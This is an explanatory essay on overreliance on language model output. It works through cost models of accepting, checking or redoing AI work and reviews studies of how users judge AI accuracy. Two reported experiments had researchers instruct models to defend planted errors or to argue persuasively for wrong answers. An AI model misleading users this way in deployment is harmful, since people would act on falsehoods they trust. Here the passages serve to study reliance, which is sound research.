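# Verification cost and the definition of appropriate reliance on language models

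## Overreliance, checking and the usual definition

Researchers usually define overreliance on AI as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. They studied it long before language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Earlier researchers could often set aside the difficulty of checking an output, but with language models, finding out whether an output is wrong can take nearly as much effort as doing the task without the AI.

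An analyst needs a ten-page summary of a 200-page report on flood defences, which she has not read. A language model writes one in a minute, and it reads well, but it may contain a wrong figure or a recommendation that is not in the report. Checking it against the report would take her about seven hours, while reading the report and writing the summary herself would take ten. So she uses the summary without checking it. By the usual definition, she has overrelied if the summary contains an error but not if it contains none, although she did the same thing in both cases.

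Checking, or verification, means finding out whether an output is correct before using it. The analyst skipped this step, which is unchecked acceptance whether the summary turns out right or wrong.

### How experiments measure overreliance

*From Process to Evidence*, a 2026 paper on lawyers' use of AI, adopts a distinction from older research on automation between trust, which is an attitude toward a tool, and reliance, which is the act of using what the tool produces. A person can have one without the other. For example, a lawyer who distrusts a chatbot may still paste its paragraph into a letter because the deadline is ten minutes away.

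Experimenters therefore measure reliance by counting people's actions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) define appropriate reliance as accepting a correct output or correcting a wrong one, underreliance as failing to accept a correct output, and overreliance as failing to correct a wrong one. They measure overreliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who search for information with conversational agents, still uses this definition.

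Suppose a person works through 30 outputs, 6 of them wrong, and accepts 4 of the 6. Her overreliance is 4/6, or 67%. If she also turns down 3 of the 24 correct outputs, her underreliance is 3/24, or 12.5%. (The 30 and the 6 match a test round that Vasconcelos and colleagues ran, in which people looked for the exit of a maze with an AI's help.)

The score doesn't reflect how long checking would have taken. Two people could both score 67% even if one could have checked each output in ten seconds (five minutes for all thirty) and the other would have needed forty minutes for each (twenty hours in all).

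The score also doesn't show why the person accepted four of the six wrong outputs. She may have checked all six and missed the errors in four, or checked only two, caught both errors, and accepted the other four unchecked. She needs a better way of checking in the first case and a reason to check more outputs in the second. The score doesn't reflect the AI's error rate either, because it covers only wrong outputs. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% whether the AI makes six errors in 30 outputs or six in 3,000.

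Some of the agreement is due to chance. The mazes had four possible exits, so a person who ignored the AI and guessed would still pick its wrong answer a quarter of the time. In an earlier version of *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues describe the general problem that a count of agreements cannot separate people who followed the AI from people who already thought the same. Some experimenters avoid this problem by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's, then counting how often people switch.

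People may check an output after accepting it, so a record of acceptance does not prove that nobody checked. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) draws on a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which 21 programmers continued to verify code suggestions after accepting them.

### Three options and what they cost

In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and verify the result. A user who already has an output faces the same choice. She can accept it, check it, or set it aside and do the task alone. Five quantities affect which option is best. The last column gives invented figures for the flood report.

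| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Flood report |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | checking cost | time and mental effort needed to check one output | 7 hours |
| D | doing cost | time and effort needed to do the task without the AI | 10 hours |
| p | error rate | probability that an output of this kind is wrong | 0.1 |
| L | error loss | what a wrong output costs if someone uses it, in the same units as V and D | 20 hours of repairs |
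| d | detection rate | probability that a check finds an error that is there | 0.8 |

V and D are the easiest to estimate, since people have a fair idea of how long it takes to read a report. The analyst does not know p. At best she can guess it from earlier summaries, and she can improve the guess only if somebody checked some of them. L is hard to estimate because it depends on what happens after the error. Twenty hours of repairs is a reasonable figure if a colleague spots the error next week, but it is far too small if the error leads a town to build its flood wall too low.

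V and d are linked because how much a check finds depends on how much effort goes into it. In Huang and colleagues' model, the chance of catching an error is zero with no effort and rises as the worker puts in more, but each further bit of effort raises it by less. A ten-minute skim of the flood report would be a check with a small V and a small d. When the worker in their model finds an error, they redo the task, which adds D to V. Redoing the task would add less than D for the analyst, since she would already have read the report.

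The ratio of V to D can vary widely even within professional work. The current version of *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases. Looking up a citation takes minutes, while doing the legal research from scratch takes far longer. The usual definition treats the lawyers and the analyst with a faulty summary the same way.

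### Why checking costs more for language models

Much of the research on reliance developed around classifiers, programs that assign one label from a fixed list, such as "will default" for a loan applicant or "fake" for a review. The user has only that label to check. Checking it can be hard, since nobody can look up today whether a borrower will default next year, but the task does not grow with the length of the output.

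Suppose a ten-page summary makes 100 factual claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most of those errors would be harmless, so measuring the error rate of summaries requires first deciding which errors count. The flood report's p of 0.1 makes sense only as the chance of an error that matters, but the person checking cannot know in advance which of the 100 claims contains that error.

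An experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, shows how the measure changes when the output is a text. Among other tasks, 77 participants had fifteen minutes to summarise a 700-word scientific article with a language model's help. The researchers had planted eleven errors in the model's account of the article, one of which replaced the particulates that sneezing flushes out with cells. They had also instructed the model to stand by its errors if challenged, so participants had to go back to the article to check its account. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the eleven errors that appeared in a participant's summary, which allowed for people who accepted part of an output and rejected the rest.

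The article is 700 words long and takes a few minutes to read, so checking was practical for these participants. But they had to know where to look, and fluent text offers few clues. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident wording as everything else. A reader who gets a patchy draft from a junior colleague can start with the weak parts. In a model's summary, the invented recommendation is as well written as the real ones, so the analyst has to check everything, pick passages at random, or accept the summary unchecked. Liu and colleagues add that models produce a lot of new text quickly, which makes verification take more effort and leads users to mistake fluency or length for accuracy.

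### Misplaced trust or a choice about effort

Many users don't check sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) tracked how people used the source links in chatbots' answers. The rates of hovering over a source and of clicking on one were both below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT's users were the most active, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high, even with a system whose references were less accurate.

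One explanation of overreliance is that people are biased, or trust the AI more than it deserves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, start from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic and slow, effortful kinds. They argue that people rarely analyse each suggestion, and instead follow a rule of thumb based on how competent they think the AI is overall. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe something similar with a newer term, "cognitive surrender", which means adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny. Their evidence comes from three experiments with more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). People surrendered more if they had higher trust in AI or a lower "need for cognition", a personality measure of how much someone likes effortful thinking.

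The rival explanation is that people choose whether to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that a person weighs the effort of checking, or of doing the task alone, against the benefit of getting it right, perhaps without being aware of it. Where checking takes about as much effort as the task, the researchers expect some people to skip it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes an earlier experiment, similar to the flood report example, in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Participants could check it by doing the reading task themselves or by working through the summary and explanation. Vasconcelos thought the two equally hard, and was not surprised that people simply accepted the AI's decision. Huang and colleagues reach a similar result in a theoretical model, where workers with no bias can delegate more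 than is good for their employer because the effort of checking falls on the worker. The model shows that such behaviour could arise from rational choice, but it is not evidence that real workers reason this way.

The two accounts overlap, since Buçinca and colleagues also say that people avoid analysing every explanation because they dislike the effort. They disagree with Vasconcelos and colleagues about how people respond to the particular case. If people accept answers unchecked as a choice about effort, they should check more when V falls or L rises. If they do so from a settled habit of deferring to the AI, lowering V should change little until something interrupts the habit.

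Buçinca and colleagues ran an experiment with 199 people, using designs that made participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait thirty seconds for it, or click to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The results fit the bias explanation, but they also fit one based on effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret such designs as reducing the effort saved by accepting the AI's suggestion, because people have to think anyway.

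Survey answers do not separate saving effort from too much faith in the system either. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check a chatbot's answer, which is how people would behave if they weighed L. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI system for literature reviews on 63 people, 22 of whom said they would accept its summaries and reports without additional checking. The more time people expected to save, the more willing they were to do so (a modest rank correlation of 0.30). Saving effort would explain that, but so would too much faith in the system, since a person who believes its reports need no checking will also expect to save more time. Both results are also based on what people say they do or would do. Some unchecked acceptance may have neither cause. *Show me the evidence* (2026) mentions plain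 error and the wish to avoid responsibility for a decision.

This dispute raises separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether it is rational to accept an output unchecked when V is close to D. The answer also depends on p, L and d, and would be worth knowing even if nobody reasoned that way. The second is whether people in fact weigh the cost of checking. They might do so and still choose badly, for instance because they greatly underestimate p.

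The third question is whether the definition of overreliance should take the cost of checking into account. Liu and colleagues argue that measures based on outcomes cannot distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, would judge reliance by what the person could expect beforehand (strategy-graded), not by how the output turned out (outcome-graded). Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance in the usual way, but when they sorted 1,339 reported AI incidents, they tested instead whether people had relied on a system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". Whether the analyst fails that test depends on what counts as "adequate", and on whether it is reasonable to expect seven hours of reading from someone who wanted a summary.

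## The argument that accepting output unchecked can be rational

Checking an output always takes time, but it helps only when it finds an error. If errors are rare or harmless, a person who checks every output can lose more time to checking than she would have lost to the errors. According to this argument, she should therefore accept such outputs unchecked, even though some will be wrong.

"Rational" here means choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost per output over many outputs of the same kind. The argument runs as follows:

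1. Accepting an output takes almost no effort, while checking it takes V.
2. A check saves something only if the output is wrong and the check finds the error.
3. Finding an error does not save the whole of L, because the person then has to do the task herself, which costs D.
4. For much of what language models write, V is close to D.
5. For many outputs, errors are so rare or so harmless that a check saves less than V on average.
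6. So a person who wants the lowest expected cost should accept those outputs unchecked.

Short versions of the argument often compare only V and D, concluding that people may as well accept the output because checking it takes nearly as long as doing the task. Other versions also include the loss. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, treats shallow review of AI-written code as a rational response when the loss from a missed defect feels remote. Both versions omit the option of not using the output at all, and a cost model shows how much that option matters.

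### The cost of each option

The comparison below is arithmetic on the quantities already defined. It does not come from a published paper, but it is a special case of the model by Huang and colleagues. The comparison assumes at first that the person makes no mistakes when she works alone, and that a check finds every error and never raises a false alarm.

A bookkeeper at a charity needs a script (a short program) to merge two years of donation records. Writing it herself would take 60 minutes, so D = 60. A language model can write one in seconds, but one in ten of its scripts for this kind of job contains an error that matters, so p = 0.1. If she finds an error, she throws the script away and writes her own.

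- **Accepting** costs nothing nine times out of ten and L the tenth time. The expected cost is pL, or 0.1 × L.
- **Checking** costs V every time, plus an hour of rewriting one time in ten. The expected cost is V + pD, or V + 6 minutes.
- **Doing the task alone** costs D, or 60 minutes.

Checking beats accepting when V + pD is less than pL, which rearranges to

p(L − D) > V.

The left side is what a check saves on average. One time in ten it replaces the loss L with an hour of rewriting. Checking beats doing the task alone when V + pD is less than D, or

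V < (1 − p)D.

The check saves the bookkeeper an hour of writing nine times out of ten, so it is worth at most 54 minutes of her time. Accepting the output unchecked beats doing the task alone when pL < D, or equivalently when L < D/p. For her, D/p is 600 minutes.

Suppose she can check the script only by reading it line by line, which takes 50 minutes. Accepting is then better than checking if L is below 560 minutes, or a little over nine hours. Above that she should check, for an expected total of 56 minutes, only four minutes less than writing the script herself.

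Now suppose she has already merged one month of records by hand, so she can run the script on that month and compare the results in 6 minutes. Suppose also that this comparison would expose any error. Checking now takes 12 minutes in all, so accepting the output unchecked is better only if L is below 120 minutes.

In a third case, the script uses functions she doesn't know and has to look up, and V is 57 minutes. If she checks, she can expect to spend 63 minutes in total, more than the 60 it takes to write the script herself, so she shouldn't check, whatever L is. She should accept the script if L is below 600 minutes and write her own if it is above.

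The table gives expected losses in minutes for three values of L. The loss from an error might be 100 minutes if the merged records only feed a rough chart, and 2,000 if donors receive wrong tax receipts that the staff have to correct.

| V | L | Accept | Check | Do it alone | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 10 | 12 | 60 | accept |
| 6 | 400 | 40 | 12 | 60 | check |
| 6 | 2,000 | 200 | 12 | 60 | check |
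| 50 | 100 | 10 | 56 | 60 | accept |
| 50 | 400 | 40 | 56 | 60 | accept |
| 50 | 2,000 | 200 | 56 | 60 | check |
| 57 | 100 | 10 | 63 | 60 | accept |
| 57 | 400 | 40 | 63 | 60 | accept |
| 57 | 2,000 | 200 | 63 | 60 | do it alone |

Her behaviour changes suddenly at a threshold. When V is 50 and L is just under 560, she spends no time checking and uses every faulty script. When L is just over 560, she spends 50 minutes checking each script and uses no faulty ones. Her expected cost is about 56 minutes either way. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for a more general model, where one worker may check and another not check at all because of a very small difference in how well they check. An employer who sees only their errors would think the two workers were very different.

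### When checking costs nearly as much as the task

The row with V = 57 and L = 2,000 shows the gap in the short version of the argument. Checking takes nearly as long as doing the task, as the argument requires, yet accepting is the worst of the three options because it loses 200 minutes on average, more than three times as long as writing the script takes. Because V is close to D, checking is not worth the time, but the bookkeeper still has to choose between using the script unchecked and not using it, and that choice depends on p and L.

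A higher V strengthens the case for accepting, up to a limit. As V rises from 6 to 54 minutes, the largest loss at which she should still accept rises from 120 to 600 minutes. Beyond 54 minutes, that loss stays at 600 because she can always write the script herself in an hour instead of checking.

That limit is D/p, so it falls as the error rate rises. When checking takes too long to be worthwhile and one script in a hundred is faulty, she should accept scripts unchecked if a fault would lose her no more than 6,000 minutes. If half are faulty, the limit is 120 minutes. A higher error rate also reduces the time she can usefully spend checking. At p = 0.5, checking takes longer on average than doing the task alone once V passes 30 minutes, because she still has to write half the scripts herself.

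Vasconcelos and colleagues expect people to skip a check that takes a lot of effort "either by overrelying or by completing the task alone". People who repeat the argument tend to leave out the second option.

Yuvaraj (2025), a legal scholar, starts from a similar premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, he criticises the claim that generative AI will make legal practice much cheaper. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (University of Auckland, 2025), he summarises his hypothesis that verification costs will grow to match any gain in efficiency, so that AI tools would often be of negligible value to lawyers.

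In the model, the gain from using AI and checking it, compared with working alone, is (1 − p)D − V. The bookkeeper gains 48 minutes when V is 6 and four minutes when V is 50, but loses three minutes when V is 57. In these terms, Yuvaraj's hypothesis is that lawyers are usually close to the last two cases. He doesn't conclude that they should accept the output unchecked, because he expects errors to be expensive. He thinks negligence claims over AI-generated advice are likely, and compares them to Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government for a report with alleged AI mistakes.

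*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) also explains lawyers' behaviour by L. It describes verification in law as costly, and argues that lawyers still check AI-drafted briefs because courts have made the penalty for not checking severe. Courts have fined or otherwise sanctioned lawyers for invented citations, and some judges require lawyers to certify how they used AI. In the model, a sanction raises L for the lawyer but does not change V or D. With V at 50 minutes, raising L from 400 to 2,000 is enough to make the bookkeeper check the output instead of accepting it.

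At V = 57, though, the same penalty would make her stop using the AI for that task rather than check its output. A rule that punishes errors can therefore increase checking only where checking takes less work than doing the task alone. If a court wants lawyers to use AI and verify its output, a penalty may not be enough, and V may also have to fall.

In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, Cook offers consulting clients a simpler graph, with the cost of errors on one axis and the cost of validation on the other. Both costs are low for image generation, since a person can tell at a glance whether a picture will do. Cook advises clients to avoid the corner where both are high, either by making errors less harmful or by reducing the cost of validation. The graph leaves out p and D. An AI that makes one error in 10,000 might be worth using even in that corner, and a person who could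 do the task in five minutes can easily do it without the AI.

A person who discards an output may go without it rather than do the task alone. *PA-User* (2026) simulates a user who accepts, verifies or discards each item depending on trust, the stakes and how much effort the user has left, and discarded items are not replaced. Many people who ask a language model for something would not otherwise have done the task, so their alternative to accepting the output is to go without.

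The bookkeeper might value the merged records at only 40 minutes of her time. She would then rather go without them, losing that 40 minutes of value, than spend an hour writing the script. Accepting the output would beat going without only if L, which includes the value she misses when the records come out wrong, were below 400. The limit is lower than before because going without is a smaller loss than an hour of work.

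### Missed errors, false alarms and human mistakes

Real checks miss things. If a check finds an error with probability d, the person still suffers the loss from the errors it misses, and the expected cost of checking becomes V + pdD + p(1 − d)L. Checking now beats accepting when

pd(L − D) > V.

Suppose the bookkeeper's line-by-line reading takes 50 minutes and finds 80% of errors. Checking is then better than accepting only if L is above 685 minutes. But at any L above 260 minutes, writing the script herself is better than checking, because she would miss some errors when she checks. So she should never check, whatever the value of L. When the same 50-minute reading caught every error, checking was the best option at any L above 560 minutes.

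A quick skim compares better than a thorough check. Suppose that five minutes of reading would find 40% of errors. With L at 400, the expected total is about 31 minutes for skimming, compared with 40 for accepting the output unchecked, 60 for doing the task alone and 56 for a perfect 50-minute check. The claim that V is close to D usually concerns a thorough check. Even where it holds, a five-minute check of the riskiest lines may be worthwhile.

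The analyst with the flood report faces the same choice, with V = 7 hours, D = 10 hours, p = 0.1, L = 20 hours and d = 0.8. On average she loses 2 hours by accepting the summary, 8.2 by checking it and 10 by doing the work herself. On those figures she is right to accept it, whether or not this summary contains an error. She should check it only if L is between 97.5 and 110 hours. Above 110, she should read the report and write the summary herself. L would be far above 110 hours if an error led a town to build its flood wall too low.

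Huang and colleagues reach the same condition for checking from a fuller model. They define a "verification surplus", which is the expected gain from a check minus its cost. If h is the probability that the worker makes a mistake when doing the task alone, their formula becomes, in the symbols used here,

pd[(1 − h)L − D] − V.

Here L includes both the benefit the worker misses and the penalty they suffer when the result is wrong. Setting h to zero gives pd(L − D) − V, which is positive exactly when checking is better than accepting.

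Human error weakens the case for doing the task alone, because spending D no longer guarantees a correct result. If the bookkeeper gets 5% of her own scripts wrong, writing one takes her 60 minutes and adds an expected loss of 0.05 × L. Accepting the AI's script is then better than writing her own as long as L is below 1,200 minutes, twice the earlier limit. If she is wrong as often as the AI, accepting is better than working alone whatever the value of L.

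Checking can also become worthwhile again. With L at 1,000 and V at 57, the expected total is 100 minutes for accepting, 110 for working alone, and 68 for a perfect check. The perfect check now gives her a script she knows is right, which she can't get by working alone. People who make mistakes at a task probably make mistakes when checking it too, but at d = 0.8 checking still has the lowest total, at about 86 minutes.

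False alarms have the opposite effect. If the bookkeeper wrongly rejects one good script in ten, she wastes an hour each time, which adds an average of 5.4 minutes per check. At V = 50, this makes writing her own script the better choice. Huang and colleagues' model includes human error but not false alarms.

The omission matters when the researchers apply the model to data from a clinician who diagnosed 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI. A diagnosis counted as a success if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone succeeded in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output in 39.5%. From these success rates and the time taken, the researchers infer that checking the AI's output took about 62% as long as diagnosing a case alone and found only 9.3% of the AI's errors.

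With a detection rate that low, checking would be worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis were about 26 times as bad as losing the time spent on a case. But the three shares correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases out of 38, so the estimate of d depends on one extra success. A clinician who misses errors could also produce the same estimate as one who finds several but wrongly overrules the AI in other cases. Huang and colleagues use the exercise to illustrate how to apply the model, and the data are too limited to support more than that.

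The basic model also assumes, for simplicity, that fixing an error takes the full D, while Huang and colleagues consider a version where the worker redoes only part of the task. If the bookkeeper could repair a faulty script in ten minutes, a 57-minute check plus any repair would take 58 minutes on average, slightly less than the 60 minutes of working alone. Because V is so close to D here, small changes in the assumptions determine whether checking is worthwhile.

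### A model with only two options

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a simpler model to explain why a rational person might follow an AI that is less accurate than she is. The person sees the AI's recommendation and makes one choice. She can accept it, or she can solve the task herself. The model has five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the AI's recommendation is correct. The AI reports it as a confidence score, and the model assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that recommendations with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time.
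- P_H is the probability that the person is correct if she solves the task herself.
- γ (gamma) is the reward for a correct final decision.
- β (beta) is the penalty for a wrong one.
- λ (lambda) is the cost of the effort of solving the task. Accepting costs no effort.

If she accepts, she gains γ when the AI is right and loses β when it is wrong, so her expected payoff is P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β. If she solves the task, it is P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ, because she pays for the effort whether or not she gets the right answer. She accepts when the first is at least as large as the second. Adding β to both sides and dividing by γ + β gives the condition

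P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

The last term is the accuracy she is willing to give up to avoid the effort. It grows with the effort and shrinks as more depends on the answer. The term is zero only when the effort is zero, and she then accepts exactly when the AI is at least as accurate as she is.

Suppose a person is right 90% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. A correct answer earns £1, a wrong one loses £1, and she counts the effort of solving the task herself as a 30p cost. She will accept any recommendation that is at least 0.9 − 0.3/2 = 75% likely to be right. Her expected payoff is 60p if she accepts the AI's answer and 50p if she solves the task, so she does better by following the AI even though she knows it is less accurate than she is.

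If solving the task took only 10p worth of effort, her threshold would be 85% and she would do it herself. She would also do it herself if the effort stayed at 30p but the reward and penalty doubled to £2 each, because her threshold would then be 82.5%.

Holstein and colleagues call this kind of deferral overreliance, and they trace it to incentives, since it can occur even when the person has perfect information. Whether it is a fault depends on how one defines the term. As a remedy, they propose paying a bonus θ (theta) for each correct answer that the person reaches alone. The condition for accepting becomes

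P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β).

A bonus of λ/P_H cancels the effort term. In the example, this bonus is about 33p. It is slightly more than the 30p of effort because she earns it only when she is right. With the bonus, she would accept only recommendations that are at least 90% likely to be correct. The researchers later tested such bonuses in an experiment with 180 people.

The acceptance rule comes from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which sets the reward for a correct decision at 1 and so gives a confidence threshold of P_H − λ/(1 + β). In one of its examples, a person who is always right (P_H = 1) accepts any recommendation whose confidence is at least 75%, because solving the task herself would reduce her reward by half a unit (λ = 0.5) and an error only changes it from +1 to −1 (β = 1).

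Bansal and colleagues used the rule to train AI systems. If people ignore the AI's advice when its confidence is low, its accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the final decisions. A system can therefore become less accurate overall and still be more useful, provided it improves on the cases where people accept its advice. On one artificial dataset, this training raised the expected payoff of the person and AI together from 0.524 to 0.606, even though the AI became less accurate.

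This two-option rule is the same as the cost model's comparison between accepting the output and doing the task alone. The person loses γ + β when the answer is wrong instead of correct, and this loss is L. The effort λ is D, the AI's error rate is p = 1 − P_AI, and the person's error rate is h = 1 − P_H. The condition then becomes (p − h)L ≤ D, or pL ≤ D for someone who never makes mistakes.

The model has no separate option to check. Bansal and colleagues mention the "cost of verifying" in their abstract, but a person in their model who doesn't accept the recommendation ignores it and solves the task from scratch. Holstein and colleagues also write about "verifying or overriding" recommendations in discussing their results, but in their model the two are one action.

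For many classification tasks this makes little difference, because checking the output means doing the task. To check whether an animal in a blurred photograph is a bear, a person has to look at the photograph and decide what it shows. It matters more for an output like the bookkeeper's script. With L at 400, she should accept the script under the two-option model, since 40 minutes is less than 60. If she could test the script in six minutes, the expected total with checking would be only 12 minutes. For any L between 120 and 600 minutes, the two-option model leads her to accept an output that she ought to check.

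Holstein and colleagues also acknowledge that the model assumes people maximise their expected payoff, while real people have biases and differ in how much risk they will take. They add that an employer would have to estimate effort and human accuracy to set the right bonus, but both are hard to observe and vary from person to person.

### Where the cost model comes from

The idea of comparing the resources a check takes with the loss it might prevent is much older than AI advice. In decision theory, the value of information is how much it lowers the expected loss of the best choice, so information that could not change the choice has no value.

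If an error in the donation records would lose the bookkeeper 40 minutes, she would not spend an hour rewriting the script to avoid it. Finding the error would not change what she does, so the check has no value to her. If the loss is between 60 and 600 minutes, she would accept the script if she could not check it, and a perfect check is worth p(L − D). Above 600 minutes, she would otherwise write her own script, and the check is worth (1 − p)D, or 54 minutes, the average writing time it saves her. The two thresholds in the cost model are therefore the value of the same check to someone who would otherwise accept the output and to someone who would otherwise do the work.

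Psychologists and economists have studied a related trade-off between effort and accuracy, where people choose between quick, rough strategies and slow, careful ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues draw on this research to explain overreliance. In earlier work on computer-based decision aids, people tended to use a strategy more when the aid made it easier. Other studies found that people chose strategies that took more effort when the rewards were higher.

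Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, involves less calculation. A satisficer takes the first option she finds that is good enough, and she may have no estimate of p or L. The bookkeeper is satisficing if she accepts a script because it runs without an error message and the merged file looks about right. When the file is for a rough chart, her choice matches the cost model's recommendation. But she will also accept the script when the file is for tax receipts, unless she raises her standard.

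## What the argument assumes about error rates, losses and repeated use

In the cost model, the bookkeeper knows that one script in ten is faulty, bears the whole loss when she uses a faulty one, and decides about each script separately. Real users often have a poor idea of the error rate, pass some of the loss on to other people, and ask the same AI for hundreds of similar outputs. Any of these differences can make it a mistake to skip a check, even when skipping it is the best choice under the cost model.

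### When the user misjudges the error rate

Suppose an undetected error would lose the bookkeeper 500 minutes, with D still at 60 and V at 6. She has used a few of the AI's scripts without trouble and believes that one in a hundred is faulty. By her estimate, a check saves 0.01 × (500 − 60) = 4.4 minutes on average, which is less than the 6 minutes it takes, so she skips it. If one script in ten is in fact faulty, a check would save 44 minutes on average, and skipping it loses her 44 − 6 = 38 minutes per script.

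The opposite mistake loses her much less time. If she believes one script in ten is faulty when only one in a hundred is, she checks them all and wastes 1.6 minutes on each.

People seem to be poor at making this estimate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with language models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants consistently overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they would rate the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities for their answers, which participants couldn't see, would rank the right one higher 75% to 78% of the time.

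Participants also responded to features of the text that had little to do with accuracy. The researchers varied the length of the explanations. The shortest were about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was, while the longer versions had medians of 64 to 115 words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. People also trusted an answer much more when it began with "I am sure" than with "I am not sure", although the researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's real confidence. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were better.

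Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better than the others at estimating the model's accuracy. For one of the models, each group's confidence differed from the model's true accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average.

The experiment probably exaggerates how far people overestimate accuracy in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The models are also old. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. This matters for the cost model because a user who could recognise doubtful outputs could check only those.

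Asking the AI how sure it is helps only partly. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time, and the gap was wider on harder questions. A user who relied on the stated confidence would put the error rate at 12% when it was 21%. Users may also misunderstand the number. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, some people took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, and others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

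Experience with one kind of task can mislead people about another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their estimate that it would answer a different question correctly. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task and used them to predict which questions people would trust each model with. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a few good answers made people overconfident. The bookkeeper might make the same mistake if she assumed that the AI's scripts for tax calculations would work well because its scripts for sorting names had.

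### Learning the error rate from feedback

The best reply to this objection is that people can learn. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, along with an AI's judgement of which colour was more common and its confidence in that judgement, and asked them whether the AI was right. The two colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. After each of 50 rounds, they found out whether they had been correct. In the group with an overconfident AI, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and only 19% in the last ten. Overall, the share of the AI's answers they judged correctly rose from 55% at first to 87% by the end.

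But they got immediate feedback without any effort. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without such feedback. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for a wrong one with others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure of.

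Among students who saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model persuaded 67% of those it had previously helped and 21% of those it had misled. Among students who got no feedback, it persuaded 38% of those it had helped and 48% of those it had misled, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust also began high and fell when students saw errors, so people who saw none had no reason to become more careful. These students were talking to a model built to persuade them and could not look anything up, which is a harder situation than most users face.

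Outside an experiment, feedback is often poor. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask language models about things they don't already know. The results of financial or career advice may take years to arrive, and a failed job application could have many causes besides the AI's advice. Users do notice some errors. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?*, 81% of 1,000 American AI users said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, though they could report only the errors they had noticed. In the same survey, 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's responses.

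In ordinary work, a person often has to check an output to find out whether it was right. If she thinks errors are rare, she doesn't check, so she may never learn that they are common. Under the cost model, her low estimate of the error rate can then justify accepting outputs unchecked, even if the estimate is wrong.

A user who knows she is unsure of the error rate p can still choose sensibly. Expected losses rise in proportion to p, so she can use the average of the rates she thinks possible. If the bookkeeper thinks 1% and 10% equally likely, she should act as though the rate were 5.5%. A 6-minute check then saves about 24 minutes on average.

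A wrong estimate also does no harm unless it changes the decision. With a 6-minute check and a 500-minute loss, she should check whenever the error rate is above about 1.4%, so she should accept the script if the rate is 1% but check it if the rate is 10%. If the only check available takes 50 minutes, the threshold rises to about 11.4%, and she should accept the script at either rate, so mistaking one for the other makes no difference. When V is close to D, a user therefore needs only a rough idea of p, but she still needs to know that it isn't, say, 30%.

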